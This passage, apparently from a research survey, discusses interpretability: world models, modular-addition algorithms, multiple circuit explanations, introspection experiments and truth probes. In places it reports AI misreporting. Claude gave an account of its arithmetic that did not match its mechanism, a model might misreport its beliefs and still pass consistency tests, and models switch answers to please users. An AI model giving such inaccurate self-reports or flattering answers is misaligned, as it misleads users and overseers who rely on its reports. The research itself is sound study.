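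Interventions could distinguish Block's machine from an agent that stores an estimate of P. Changing one row of the machine's table changes only one choice. If a researcher changed a stored estimate from 0.7 to 0.3, the agent should start stepping left at k = 3 instead of k = 7, and its other choices involving the door should change to match.

Richens and colleagues worry that such arguments may be circular. When researchers change an activation, they require the agent to act as though the environment had changed. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that an agent that responds suitably to enough changes in its environment must have a causal world model, one that captures what causes what. Assuming that the agent will respond suitably is therefore close to assuming that it has a world model.

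This objection is not serious when researchers measure the network's response instead of assuming it, as Li and colleagues did when they edited the Othello network's internal representation of the board. Passing such a test may be a large part of what having a world model means, but the network could have failed by predicting moves that still fitted the original board. The objection does apply to conclusions that go beyond the interventions researchers have tried, such as the claim that a network would respond correctly to every possible edit.

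The algorithm works without access to an agent's activations, but it can miss information that the agent fails to use well. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have a world model and still plan badly, in which case a probe might find a model that the algorithm misses. Similarly, the taxi model trained on random walks failed strict behavioural tests, but Beckmann and colleagues later found an accurate map in its activations.

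### How far the theorem applies to language models

The theorem could in principle apply to a language model that acts as an agent, for example by operating a website. Cifuentes's version allows for tokens being chosen at random. But the model has no fixed list of states, the website may change, and much of what matters, such as what other users are doing, is hidden from the model.

The failure rate is also hard to check, because it compares the agent with a perfect one. For these either-or goals, a tester can't know how well a perfect agent would do without knowing the probabilities the algorithm is supposed to recover. A tester who already knows them can still use the algorithm to find out whether the agent's choices reflect them.

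A more modest result may fit language models better. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents able to carry out a range of intentions expressed in language must have partial world models, which cover only the states and actions relevant to those intentions. An agent that reliably books flights on a website would need to predict what the booking buttons do, but not how the rest of the site works.

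Both results are about agents that act successfully, but a language model's original training only requires it to predict text. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that this training may produce an implicit world model, because the text describes many actions and their consequences. But it does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or long series of events. So a model that describes the website fluently may still not meet the theorem's conditions, which require it to achieve goals there.

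## Addition done by different methods

Richens and colleagues' algorithm recovers information from an agent's choices, but not how the agent makes them. Small networks trained on arithmetic are useful for studying methods because researchers can test them on every possible input. Vafa and colleagues used a harder question to tell the taxi models apart, but this can't work for two networks that answer every question correctly.

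The usual task is modular addition, which is how people add hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because counting starts again after 12, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, which allows only 59 × 59 = 3,481 ordered pairs of inputs. For each pair, a network scores all 59 possible answers, and the highest-scoring one is its answer.

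### The clock and the pizza

During training, a network learns a list of values for each number. In about a third of the one-layer networks, these lists formed circles, with the numbers spaced around them like hours on a clock face. In the others, they formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Among the networks with circles, they found two main methods, which they called the clock and the pizza. Both can be illustrated on an ordinary clock face, where each hour takes up 30°.

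The clock method adds angles. To add 10 and 3, it adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it has to use identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other.

The pizza method uses the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint lies close to the centre of the clock face, at an angle of 15°. The midpoints for 11 and 2 and for 12 and 1 are at the same angle but further out. The midpoint for 8 and 5, which also add up to 1, is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°. All the pairs that add up to 1 therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. This divides the face into thin slices, with two opposite slices for each answer.

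The network has to double the angle to get from the slice to the answer. Doubling 15° gives 30°, and doubling 195° gives 390°, so both lead to 1 o'clock. A network can approximate this without multiplying the two numbers' coordinates together. It can ignore the signs of the midpoint's coordinates, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

If a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer and w is the angle between one number and the next, the two methods give c these scores:

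- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The term they share is largest when c is the correct answer, so both methods choose it. The extra term in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, as a fraction of the circle's radius. It makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are:

| Sum | Answer | Clock score for the answer | Pizza score for the answer |
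|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The pizza method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly so. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles got every answer right.

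### Measures that tell the methods apart

Before these reductions, both networks were 100% accurate, so their answers did not reveal their methods. Zhong and colleagues found evidence of the methods in the scores. They grouped the sums by the difference between the two numbers, then divided how much the correct answer's score varied within each group by how much it varied overall. They called this ratio distance irrelevance. It is low if the difference largely determines the score, as in the pizza formula. The pizza network had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

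This measure uses only output scores, so it provides behavioural evidence. The other main measure, gradient symmetricity, requires access to the network's internals. It compares how an answer's score changes when the point for each of the two numbers is moved slightly. In the pizza method, only the midpoint matters, so both changes have the same effect. In the clock method, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for the pizza network and 33.36% for the clock network.

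Isolating single circles is also an internal test, because it changes the values the network stores for each number. The researchers isolated each of the pizza network's three main circles and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the clock formula about 75%.

Networks that always give the same answers may therefore differ in finer behaviour. They are not perfect mimics of the kind Anderson described, and testers can use output scores to distinguish them, as Devitt expects scientists to use new instruments to distinguish rival theories. But a tester who had never heard of the pizza method would have had little reason to sort the scores by the difference between the two numbers. Even a low distance irrelevance shows only that the scores vary with this difference, a pattern that some other method might also produce.

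### One method or two

In a later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are low-level variants of one abstract method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, only one whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 meets both.

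According to McCracken and colleagues, each circle in the network provides a rougher clue of this kind. It raises the scores of a set of candidates that includes the correct answer, and when the scores from several circles are added, the correct answer clearly scores highest. They compare the clock and the pizza to two versions of a search program that store their data differently but use the same method.

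Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two kinds of network are nearly the same even in their details. They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined groups of neurons associated with a single circle. The clock network's activations formed a filled disc, like the midpoints in the pizza method, and looked almost identical to those of the pizza network. If the clock network had added the angles by this stage, its activations should have formed a ring.

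Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They also found that neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures always separates the two types of network. The types still differ on average, especially in gradient symmetricity, and a few neurons in the supposed clock networks seem to combine the two numbers in a more clock-like way. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a 2026 paper on modular multiplication, cites both the discovery of two algorithms and the later unification.

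If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the clock and the pizza are no longer a good example of trained networks using entirely different methods. The difference in output scores was real, but it did not justify the conclusion that one network added angles. Their own experiments provide a better example. One type of network starts by adding the stored values for the two numbers, and its activations form a disc. Another type receives the two values side by side and keeps track of both positions, so its activations form the surface of a doughnut. The disc keeps only some of the information in the doughnut.

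These two types of network lie near opposite extremes on Zhong and colleagues' measures, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider their overall computation the same, because both turn a pair of positions on a circle into the position of the answer. Whether the networks use one method or two depends on how detailed a description of a method has to be. Correct answers show that a network can add modulo 59, but not whether it keeps the two numbers separate as it adds them.

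### How many explanations fit one network

Looking inside a network may not show which method it uses either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for explaining a network's mechanism pick out a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, on the logical function XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

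The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for circuits, the parts of a network used to explain what the whole does. They deleted everything outside each possible circuit and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in a circuit that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in all.

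They repeated the experiment with other small networks, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since adding an unnecessary connection to a working circuit can produce another working circuit. But keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation.

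One reason for the surplus is that deleting the rest of a network shows what a circuit can do alone, not what it does in the intact network. In a simple example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit is enough by itself, so the output alone cannot show whether the explanation should mention A, B or both. Setting A to 0 while the input is 1 does show this. If the network relied only on A, its output would become 0, but B keeps it at 1.

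More than one explanation can fit the results of interventions. Méloux and colleagues also searched the XOR network for places where changing the activations had exactly the effects that a given algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. They suggest stricter standards that require an explanation to also account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

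Researchers have found similar problems in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds many circuits for the same task in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but reports that they carry out the same function, which would make their differences less serious. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, finds that the alternative circuits it identifies are not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. It finds that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

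Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence identifies a group of explanations that the tests tried so far cannot distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

This problem affects claims about intermediate steps the most. Two explanations of the XOR network may disagree about whether any neuron represents "both inputs are 1". The claim that the Othello network represents the board is less affected, because Li and colleagues changed discs on many boards and the predicted moves changed to match. An explanation that left out the board would have to predict all of those changes in some other way.

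### Claude's account of its own arithmetic

Language models can also do modular addition, for example when someone asks which month comes six months after August. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for months, weekdays and hours as for ordinary sums.

Unlike the small networks, a language model can also describe how it adds. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. For example, if the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

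When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic found no sign that it had used this method. Claude had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, whereas training had shaped the two paths directly, without giving the model any description of them.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) regard parallel mechanisms as a sign that these models' understanding is radically different from people's. Combining an estimate of a sum's size with a calculation of its last digit is not so strange, though, since people sometimes check sums this way. The larger difference is that people can usually report that they used this method.

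A model's self-report is behavioural evidence, but it is only good evidence about a mechanism if a different mechanism would have led to a different report. Claude would probably have described carrying the 1 however it had added the numbers, so its description is very weak evidence of its method, and would have been even if it were correct. This differs from a model writing out the carrying before it answers, because those written steps can affect the answer.

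### Asking a model about an inserted concept

Researchers can test whether a self-report can depend on the state it describes by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this at Anthropic with several Claude models. He recorded a model's activations on a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern associated with dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

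Naming the concept is not enough to demonstrate introspection. The injected pattern makes the model more likely to write "dust", so the model might name the concept without any information about its own state. Lindsey therefore counted an answer as a success only if the model first said that it had noticed something, and only then mentioned the concept, naming it correctly.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the pattern inserted at the best layer and strength Lindsey found. Usually they detected nothing. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", Opus 4.1 output a denial that it had detected anything, followed by the statement that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

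Several controls make a shallow explanation less likely:

- Without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to detect one in 100 trials.
- Injecting concepts did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".
- When the prompt invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, its detection rate was still 18%. It was therefore probably not answering "yes" just to be able to mention the concept.

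Random patterns had to be much stronger for the model to detect them at all, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for that word into its earlier activations, it tended to say the word was intended. Its report therefore depended on its activations as well as on the conversation, although the injection made the report misleading.

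Several groups have since repeated the main experiment on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of the injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%.

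"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses had no apparent connection to the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, a model that names the right concept does so because the injection has made that word more likely.

They also used stricter controls. At many injection layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. This suggests a bias towards answering "yes" to such questions. Even at one of the better settings, 29% of injections led Qwen to report feeling as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the bias does not explain the whole effect, but it would have inflated a detection rate measured without these controls.

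*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the effect inside Gemma3-27B, a smaller model. One set of features makes the model answer "no" by default, and an injection activates other features that suppress the first set. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results. Before it was trained to be an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

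When the same study removed an activation pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model's original denials were therefore poor evidence that it had no information about the injections. Detection can also depend heavily on wording. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Llama-70B detected injections with 75.2% accuracy by default, but 37.9% after reading a document about introspection.

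*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions what that detection consists of. A model might represent a fact about its own state, or it might be sensitive to irregularities and report them as injected thoughts. One test is to compare changes to the activations with similarly odd changes to the text. *Latent Introspection* describes a study in which models could not reliably tell the two apart, which suggests a general ability to detect anomalies. The "yes" of a model with only this general ability would still depend on its activations, unlike Claude's account of carrying the 1, but the model might have no information about whether the oddity came from inside the network or from the prompt.

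## Beliefs measured in answers and in activations

People work out what others believe by comparing what they say with what they do. Someone who says rain is likely but leaves the umbrella at home gives mixed evidence of believing it. Researchers can similarly check whether a language model's statements agree with its decisions. They can also search its activations for a state that marks claims as true or false. A model might pass one of these tests and fail the other.

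### One number behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder ask whether a single hidden number can predict a model's answers about a case, such as a patient who may have chronic kidney disease. The number, z, lies between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. Because z is a latent variable, which can't be observed directly, they infer it from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others.

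Bets show how this works. Suppose a model can accept a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. The average gain is zr − (1 − z), which is positive if z is above 1/(r + 1). A model with a belief of 0.3 that wants as many points as possible should choose as follows:

| Bet | Accept if the belief is above | Average gain at a belief of 0.3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
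| 2 to 1 | 33.3% | −0.1 points | Refuse |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 0.5 points | Accept |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 2 points | Accept |
| 19 to 1 | 5% | 5 points | Accept |

An observer who saw only the first two choices could infer that z is between 0.2 and 0.33. The observer could then predict that the model would accept the other two bets and, if asked, would call the disease fairly unlikely.

Real models do not switch so sharply, so Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability of accepting rises gradually with z:

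logit Pr(accept) = α + β · logit(z)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The constants α and β describe how the model responds to a particular prompt. β must be positive, and a larger β means the model switches more sharply from refusing to accepting. If β is 4 and the switch is centred on one third, a model with a belief of 0.3 accepts the 2 to 1 bet about 35% of the time. With the same β and the switch centred on one fifth, the model accepts the 4 to 1 bet about 90% of the time. When a prompt asks for a numerical probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the answers scatter around z itself.

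Because β is positive, the link between belief and action is monotone, so a higher z never makes the model less likely to bet on the disease. Without some such restriction, the claim that one number predicts all the answers would be true of any model, even one whose answers were unrelated to one another, because the digits of a number can encode any list of answers. For example, 0.1011 might mean "accept, refuse, accept, accept". Anderson's theorem about mental images supports a similar conclusion, that a hypothesis about an inner state predicts nothing without limits on how the state can produce behaviour.

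Smolin and Wilder also tried two looser versions, one with two hidden numbers and one with a more flexible link. Neither predicted the answers noticeably better.

### How well the number predicts

The study tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The first used patients from an American health survey. In the second, the model read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

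For each case, the researchers collected 16 outputs. Three were assessments of probability: a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and four were the bets in the table. For four more, the researchers gave the model the corresponding thresholds directly, for example by telling it to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. For the last four, they told it how many times worse it was to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. A perfectly consistent model would make the same four decisions whether they were framed as bets, thresholds or relative harms.

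Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on some cases and made predictions for others. They inferred z from the three assessments to predict the decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the assessments. For highly capable models, the predictions correctly ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for weak models.

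These predictions were for new cases but familiar kinds of question. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the constants on two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the domains, and then changed the framing and the domain together. For the most capable models, the ordering was still almost perfect and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. This is the best evidence in the study that the number is more than a summary of how a model responds to particular prompts. Weaker models lost much more accuracy.

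A single stated probability measured z well. For the best models, it had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, measured as improvement over guessing. For example, if guessing put 50% of pairs in the right order, all the answers put 90% in order, and the stated probability alone put 87% in order, its share would be 37/40, or about 93%.

Weaker models were often inconsistent between framings. Many needed a higher probability before they would act if the prompt described the decision as a bet. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model tested. Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that an inconsistent model has no degrees of belief, since its choices in every framing may still depend on the same estimate of probability. The model may start acting at the wrong probability, much as a person who dislikes gambling might refuse a favourable bet.

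It is less clear whether the belief belongs to the model or to a single copy of it that has reasoned about the case. The prompts asked the model to reason before answering, and its reasoning varied between attempts. For two of the models, the researchers sampled five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So a model's weights may generally incline it to judge a case one way, but two copies that have reasoned differently may reach different beliefs about it.

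Smolin and Wilder say that they test prediction, not inner states, and that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that it is evidence of belief. For an interpretationist, good prediction of this kind is most of what belief requires. For someone who thinks that belief requires an internal representation, z might only summarise a pattern in the answers. If a model became more likely to say "yes" about older patients, whatever the question, one number would also predict its answers well. That explanation doesn't fit the strongest models, which moved their switching points roughly as the prompts instructed. But their behaviour still doesn't show which internal state, if any, corresponds to z.

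### When stated probabilities and decisions disagree

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the probability a model states could be the belief behind its decisions. They derive two conditions for this. The stated probability must be sufficient, meaning that once it is known, the model's decision gives no further information about the true answer. The model's decisions must also change monotonically with the stated probability.

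Suppose a model states a 30% chance of disease for each of 200 patients, and 60 of them are ill. The stated probability is right on average. But suppose the model also diagnoses the disease in 50 of the patients, and 25 of those (50%) are ill, compared with 35 (23%) of the other 150. The model must have used information about the patients in its diagnoses that its stated probability left out, so the stated probability is not sufficient.

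Yamin and colleagues gave four medical tasks to four models, including two settings of GPT-5. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of sufficiency, though the failures were often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% or 6% for each of the others. For two of those others, the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no reduction.

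The models did better on monotonicity. Nine combinations clearly met the condition, and six were consistent with a weaker version in which a higher stated probability sometimes makes no difference. Only Llama's decisions about children with fever clearly violated monotonicity.

If nobody knows what the model prefers, a test of this kind can establish no more than the two conditions. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model meets both, its decisions could have come from a roughly rational agent that believed the stated probabilities. They describe passing as closer to "failing to falsify" a reported belief than to proving that the model holds it. A sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

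A failure is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the stated number is an incomplete report. The model could still have a definite degree of belief. When Smolin and Wilder applied a similar test to z, which they had inferred from all 16 outputs, the decisions of highly capable models gave little information about the true answer beyond what z provided.

Other studies test whether a model's probabilities agree with one another. If a model estimates that 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a disease, and that a third of patients smoke, its estimate for all patients should be 20%. Yamin and colleagues found that models often broke this rule by much more than a statistical program trained on the true figures. Models that did well in the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well in this one.

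*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models' stated beliefs often violate basic rules of probability when researchers ask for them in separate conversations. The stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue, but models that answered without reasoning first did not update their probabilities accurately when given new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models violate logical and probabilistic principles less often than smaller ones.

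These findings conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they seem to. A model that always stated half the probability it should would be incoherent, because its probabilities for the disease and its absence would add up to 50%. But it would still rank all the patients correctly, and an observer who learned that it halves probabilities could predict its decisions from its answers. People often state incoherent probabilities too, and few would conclude from that alone that people have no beliefs.

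Consistent answers can also be misleading. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions in which the model must secretly choose a target and keep to it. If the model has said only that the target is an animal and lives in the sea, the target could change from a whale to a shark without contradicting either answer, so the answers would not reveal the change.

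### Four standards for an inner belief

When Herrmann and Levinstein proposed their standards in 2024, they doubted that researchers could find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone. Economists can measure people's beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts, but nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear whether a model would care about money. But researchers can read and change all of a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal representation of truth, a state that marks a claim as true or false and helps determine the output.

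Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this doubt about behaviour, since they found stable patterns in the most capable models without assuming that the models wanted the points. But those patterns are not internal representations. For an inner state to count as belief-like, Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards:

- **Accuracy:** the state marks claims correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
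- **Coherence:** the marks fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a claim and its denial get opposite ones.
- **Uniformity:** the model marks truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the marks to produce its output. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", a model asked what to take out in the rain might recommend a newspaper.

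A state can meet each standard to varying degrees. Accuracy is hard to test widely because researchers need claims whose truth is settled. Among such claims, the true ones are nearly the same as those with some other property, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A state that tracked one of these properties could be accurate and coherent without representing truth.

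The uniformity requirement is partly practical. A model that marked truth differently for every subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read its beliefs about a new subject. Testing whether a model uses a belief is harder than testing whether it uses a representation of grammatical number, because a model can use a true belief to inform someone or to mislead them. Researchers therefore do not always know how the output should change when they alter the belief.

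### Truth probes and negated sentences

Early searches for such a state each relied too heavily on a single standard. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were accurate, but the statements contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. It stayed low even when they included other negated sentences in the training. The probes had evidently learned to detect something that coincided with truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

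In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes to give consistent answers to a statement and its negation, without labelling either as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too, because many properties other than truth satisfy the same requirement. Being widely believed by Westerners, for example, is usually true of either a claim or its denial, but not both.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a model's activations for true and false statements separate along a straight line, which researchers call a truth direction. They also tested Use by moving the activations along such a direction to see if the model changed its answer about whether a statement was true.

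*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) supports part of Marks and Tegmark's claim by comparing their probes with a program that uses only a statement's wording. After training on sentences about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, the program did no better than chance on sentences about Spanish translations. The probes were 97% accurate on the same task for models with 13 billion and 70 billion weights, so wording alone could not have produced that result.

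The probes did much worse when trained only on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences. The program that used wording got every answer wrong, the probe on the 13-billion-weight model was 7% accurate, and the one on the 70-billion-weight model was 55% accurate. A probe that had learned to detect the order of the numbers would score far below chance on this test, because the bigger number comes first in a true "larger than" sentence and second in a true "smaller than" sentence.

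In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that negation causes a similar reversal, but only in some layers. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." By the fourth of its 32 layers, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new sentences of this kind. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 systematically classified true ones as false and false ones as true. From the middle layers on, the probes classified both correctly.

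A probe would show this reversal if it detected that Paris and France belong together. It would then give high scores to both the true sentence "Paris is in France" and the false sentence "Paris is not in France". The model seems to combine that association with the word "not" only later in its computation.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models use two directions, one that marks truth in general and one whose meaning reverses in negated sentences. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the difference between true and false statements each direction explained. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one. The two directions may therefore reflect a stage in the model's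 processing rather than a permanent way of encoding truth.

This also affects how to interpret the earlier failures. A probe on an early layer may fail the coherence standard because the model has not finished processing the sentence. Its failure is good evidence about that layer, but not about the whole model.

### How general truth directions are

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether the same direction works for harder statements. Probes trained on simple facts did badly on sentences that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Training on a two-city version did not help much. Given one true and one false five-city sentence, the resulting probe scored the true one higher only 57% of the time. A probe trained on the five-city sentences did so 82% of the time, so the activations contained information about truth that the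 two-city probe missed.

For arithmetic with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, even probes trained on that task did poorly. But the models had at most 9 billion weights, and the researchers did not check whether the models could tell if such equations were correct. If a model cannot tell, it has no belief about the equation for a probe to find.

The truth direction also depended on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the direction nearly perpendicular to the original. But probes trained on two-step arithmetic worked much better on simple facts when the prompt included such a question. A model may judge truth more uniformly when its task requires a judgement.

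In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B with statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and found that a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on real-world facts could also classify statements about what Frodo does in *The Lord of the Rings*.

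The same probes did little better than chance at detecting lies told to please a user. To collect such lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a message from a user who had relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, because they took the model's first answer to be its belief. But a person might reasonably defer to someone with a doctorate in the subject. If the user had persuaded the model, its new answer was sincere, and a good probe for belief should not flag it.

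The probes also failed on a set of statements in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this set, the researchers labelled true statements as lies because the statements went against what the user expected. Since these labels no longer matched the truth, the failure is not evidence that the probes cannot detect it.

When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of statement together, it worked well on all of them, so a general direction did exist despite the earlier failures. But it did badly in a test of Use. Pushing the activations along specialised directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing them along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The general direction therefore comes close to meeting the standards of accuracy and uniformity, but the model may not rely on it. Steering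 can disturb other parts of the computation, so this result does not prove that the model doesn't use the direction, but it is a reason not to call the direction the model's beliefs.

### Whether models have degrees of confidence

Even a reliable truth direction might not represent how confident a model is. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that language models plausibly have credences, or degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They use "credences" to mean real mental states that help cause behaviour, as they do in people, not just numbers that fit a model's choices.

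As they point out, their argument resembles the success argument for scientific realism. If a model can find its way around a simulated building and describe it, degrees of confidence about the layout might explain its success, but so might statistical patterns in language. Keeling and Street accept that probes have detected information about truth in activations, but point out that a desire could also carry such information if a model tended to "want" true things. And a state that marks a claim as true may not represent how likely the claim is, such as 60% or 90%.

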